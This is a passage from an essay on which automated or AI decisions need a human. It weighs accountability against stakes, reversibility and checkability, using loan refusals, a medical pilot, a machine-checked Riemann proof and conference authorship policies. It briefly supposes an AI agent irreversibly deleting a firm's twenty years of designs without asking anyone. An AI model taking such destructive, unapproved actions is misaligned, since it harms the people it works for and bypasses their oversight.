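The Riemann proof shows that checking a result may depend very little on the person or system that produced it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A sceptic has to trust the checking software and confirm that the final formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but doesn't have to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic.

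Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost 600 days to get through 17 million lines. The computer can establish that the proof is correct even if nobody can explain why it works.

### Trivial decisions caught and grave ones missed

The accountability criterion requires a human for the first four decisions but not for the deletion, the only one that is certainly permanent. Few people, on reflection, would spend twenty minutes of an officer's time on a $300 loan but let an agent erase twenty years of work without asking anyone. This judgment counts against the criterion without the circularity of assuming that the rival criteria are right.

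The criterion covers too many decisions because people may question decisions of any size. Someone can demand reasons for being refused a mortgage or a phone loan, so we can't tell from the right to ask which decision matters more.

The criterion also can't explain why the doctor's role in the Utah pilot shrinks as evidence accumulates. The 501st patient has as much right to an answer as the first, so on the strong reading a doctor would have to keep deciding indefinitely. If doctors find no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a system with that rate would make none in 100 patients about 5 per cent of the time. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the equivalent figure is 0.6 per cent. These figures assume that the doctors notice every serious mistake and that later patients resemble earlier ones. The weekly sample is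 a sensible precaution in case either assumption is wrong.

The decisions that the criterion misses are more worrying. The engineering firm mostly harms itself, but a public agency can do grave harm to people who don't know they are entitled to an answer, or who aren't entitled to one. Suppose a security service's software puts the courier on a secret watchlist. She can't question a decision she never hears about, and the law may give her no right to reasons even if she finds out. On the accountability criterion, secrecy would remove a reason for having a human decide, so an organisation could automate more by making itself harder to question.

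Canada's directive has a similar gap because it sorts decisions by impact only if they fall within its scope. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive excludes national security systems and decisions that don't directly affect people's rights, privileges or interests. The guide still urges departments to follow as many of the requirements as they can when they use national security systems for administrative decisions.

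A defender could widen the criterion to include internal accountability, which would cover the deleted designs because the firm's owners could demand an explanation from whoever let the agent delete them. But the wider criterion would also cover almost every other decision employees make, since they answer to a manager for almost everything they do, including which printer paper they order.

The boundary also moves whenever a law creates or removes a right to ask. On 20 November 2026, consumers in much of the EU gained a new right to human intervention in automated credit assessments. If the courier lived there, her phone loan might have fallen outside the criterion one day and inside it the next, even though the risk to her and the chance of a mistake had not changed. The new right would not have affected her van loan, which was business borrowing. The Government of Canada's *Amendments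 to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced that the directive had been extended to internal services, such as hiring, after its third review in 2023.

Stakes, reversibility and checkability have faults too. Somebody has to estimate the stakes, and a bank may underestimate the harm to an applicant. Reversibility protects people only if someone notices the mistake, and even then the courier may have missed a month's rent by the time the app reopens her account. Checkability would reserve the $300 loan for a human, and it can also allow a harmful act. A computer could verify that a program deletes exactly the files on a list, but this wouldn't show that deleting them was wise.

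### A conference that wants authors to understand their papers

Mathematicians have little reason to ask the author of a machine-checked proof whether the result is correct, but they may still want the author to explain it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made such an explanation a condition of submission for its 2027 meeting. STOC allows authors to use AI in preparing papers if they disclose any substantive use. All listed authors must be human and are responsible for what they submit.

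STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions about their own results, which defeats much of the purpose of a meeting. The programme committee therefore limits each author to five submissions and publishes them all under the authors' names, partly because authors "should be willing to stand behind their work".

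Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides and edit the recording, but a visible human author has to give the talk, which should reflect the authors' understanding. The video can't correct an error or supply a missing proof, so the paper has to be complete without it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. They could therefore reject a paper with a correct proof because none of its authors could explain it.

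These rules fit a demanding version of the middle reading. The committee wants a human for a reason that doesn't depend on stakes, reversibility or checkability, but it doesn't need that human to have produced the result.

The video is an imperfect test, since an author could rehearse an AI-written script. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but live questioning takes time, and STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

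FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, has also relaxed its rules. It prohibited text generated by language models in 2026, but for 2027 it allows authors to create content with AI if they disclose this appropriately and remain fully responsible for the work (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). AI systems still can't be authors.

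Academic conferences can separate understanding from production because a paper can wait until its author has studied it. The courier's bank could likewise have an officer study the model's reasons for a refusal before meeting her, and the officer might explain them better than a colleague who had made the decision in a hurry. But an author who can't explain a paper at a conference risks losing a publication, whereas if the officer can't explain the refusal, the courier goes without a van unless the bank adopts a similar rule and withdraws refusals that nobody can defend.

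### A right to ask as a sign of high stakes

A defender of the accountability criterion can argue that a right to ask is a good sign that a decision is important, even though the right doesn't make it important. Legislatures usually create such rights because people have suffered from decisions they couldn't challenge. Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. If either gives the courier a right against her bank, lawmakers have judged that this kind of decision can seriously affect her.

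Relying on the legislature's judgement has practical advantages. The bank doesn't have to estimate the harm to applicants, which it has a financial reason to play down. A legal right is harder to adjust than a questionnaire that a department completes about its own system. The sign is also easy to use when nobody knows the stakes. A company that gives an AI agent an unfamiliar task could tell it to stop whenever an outsider might be entitled to reasons, even if the company can't list every harm the agent might do.

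How reliably a right to reasons indicates high stakes depends on the law. American lenders must give reasons for refusing a small loan as well as a large one, so the right doesn't distinguish the phone loan from a mortgage there. The lack of such a right is even weaker evidence that the stakes are low. Lawmakers may have considered the decision harmless, but they may also never have thought about it, or have given in to an industry that didn't want to explain its decisions.

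Even when the sign is accurate, a legislature that has judged the stakes has usually also chosen the remedy, which may be a written explanation, a review on request or a human decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires the delivery app's managers to explain certain decisions, but reserves only some of those for humans. If the managers had a person make all of them, they would replace the legislature's judgement with their own and take reviewers' time away from closed accounts to spend it on unpaid deliveries.

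The defence therefore supports treating a right to ask about a decision as a reason to examine it more closely. The bank could start by listing the decisions that outsiders may question, then use the likely harm and the chance of undoing it to choose which ones its officers should make. It would still need a separate way to find decisions like the engineering firm's deletion, which would never appear on such a list.
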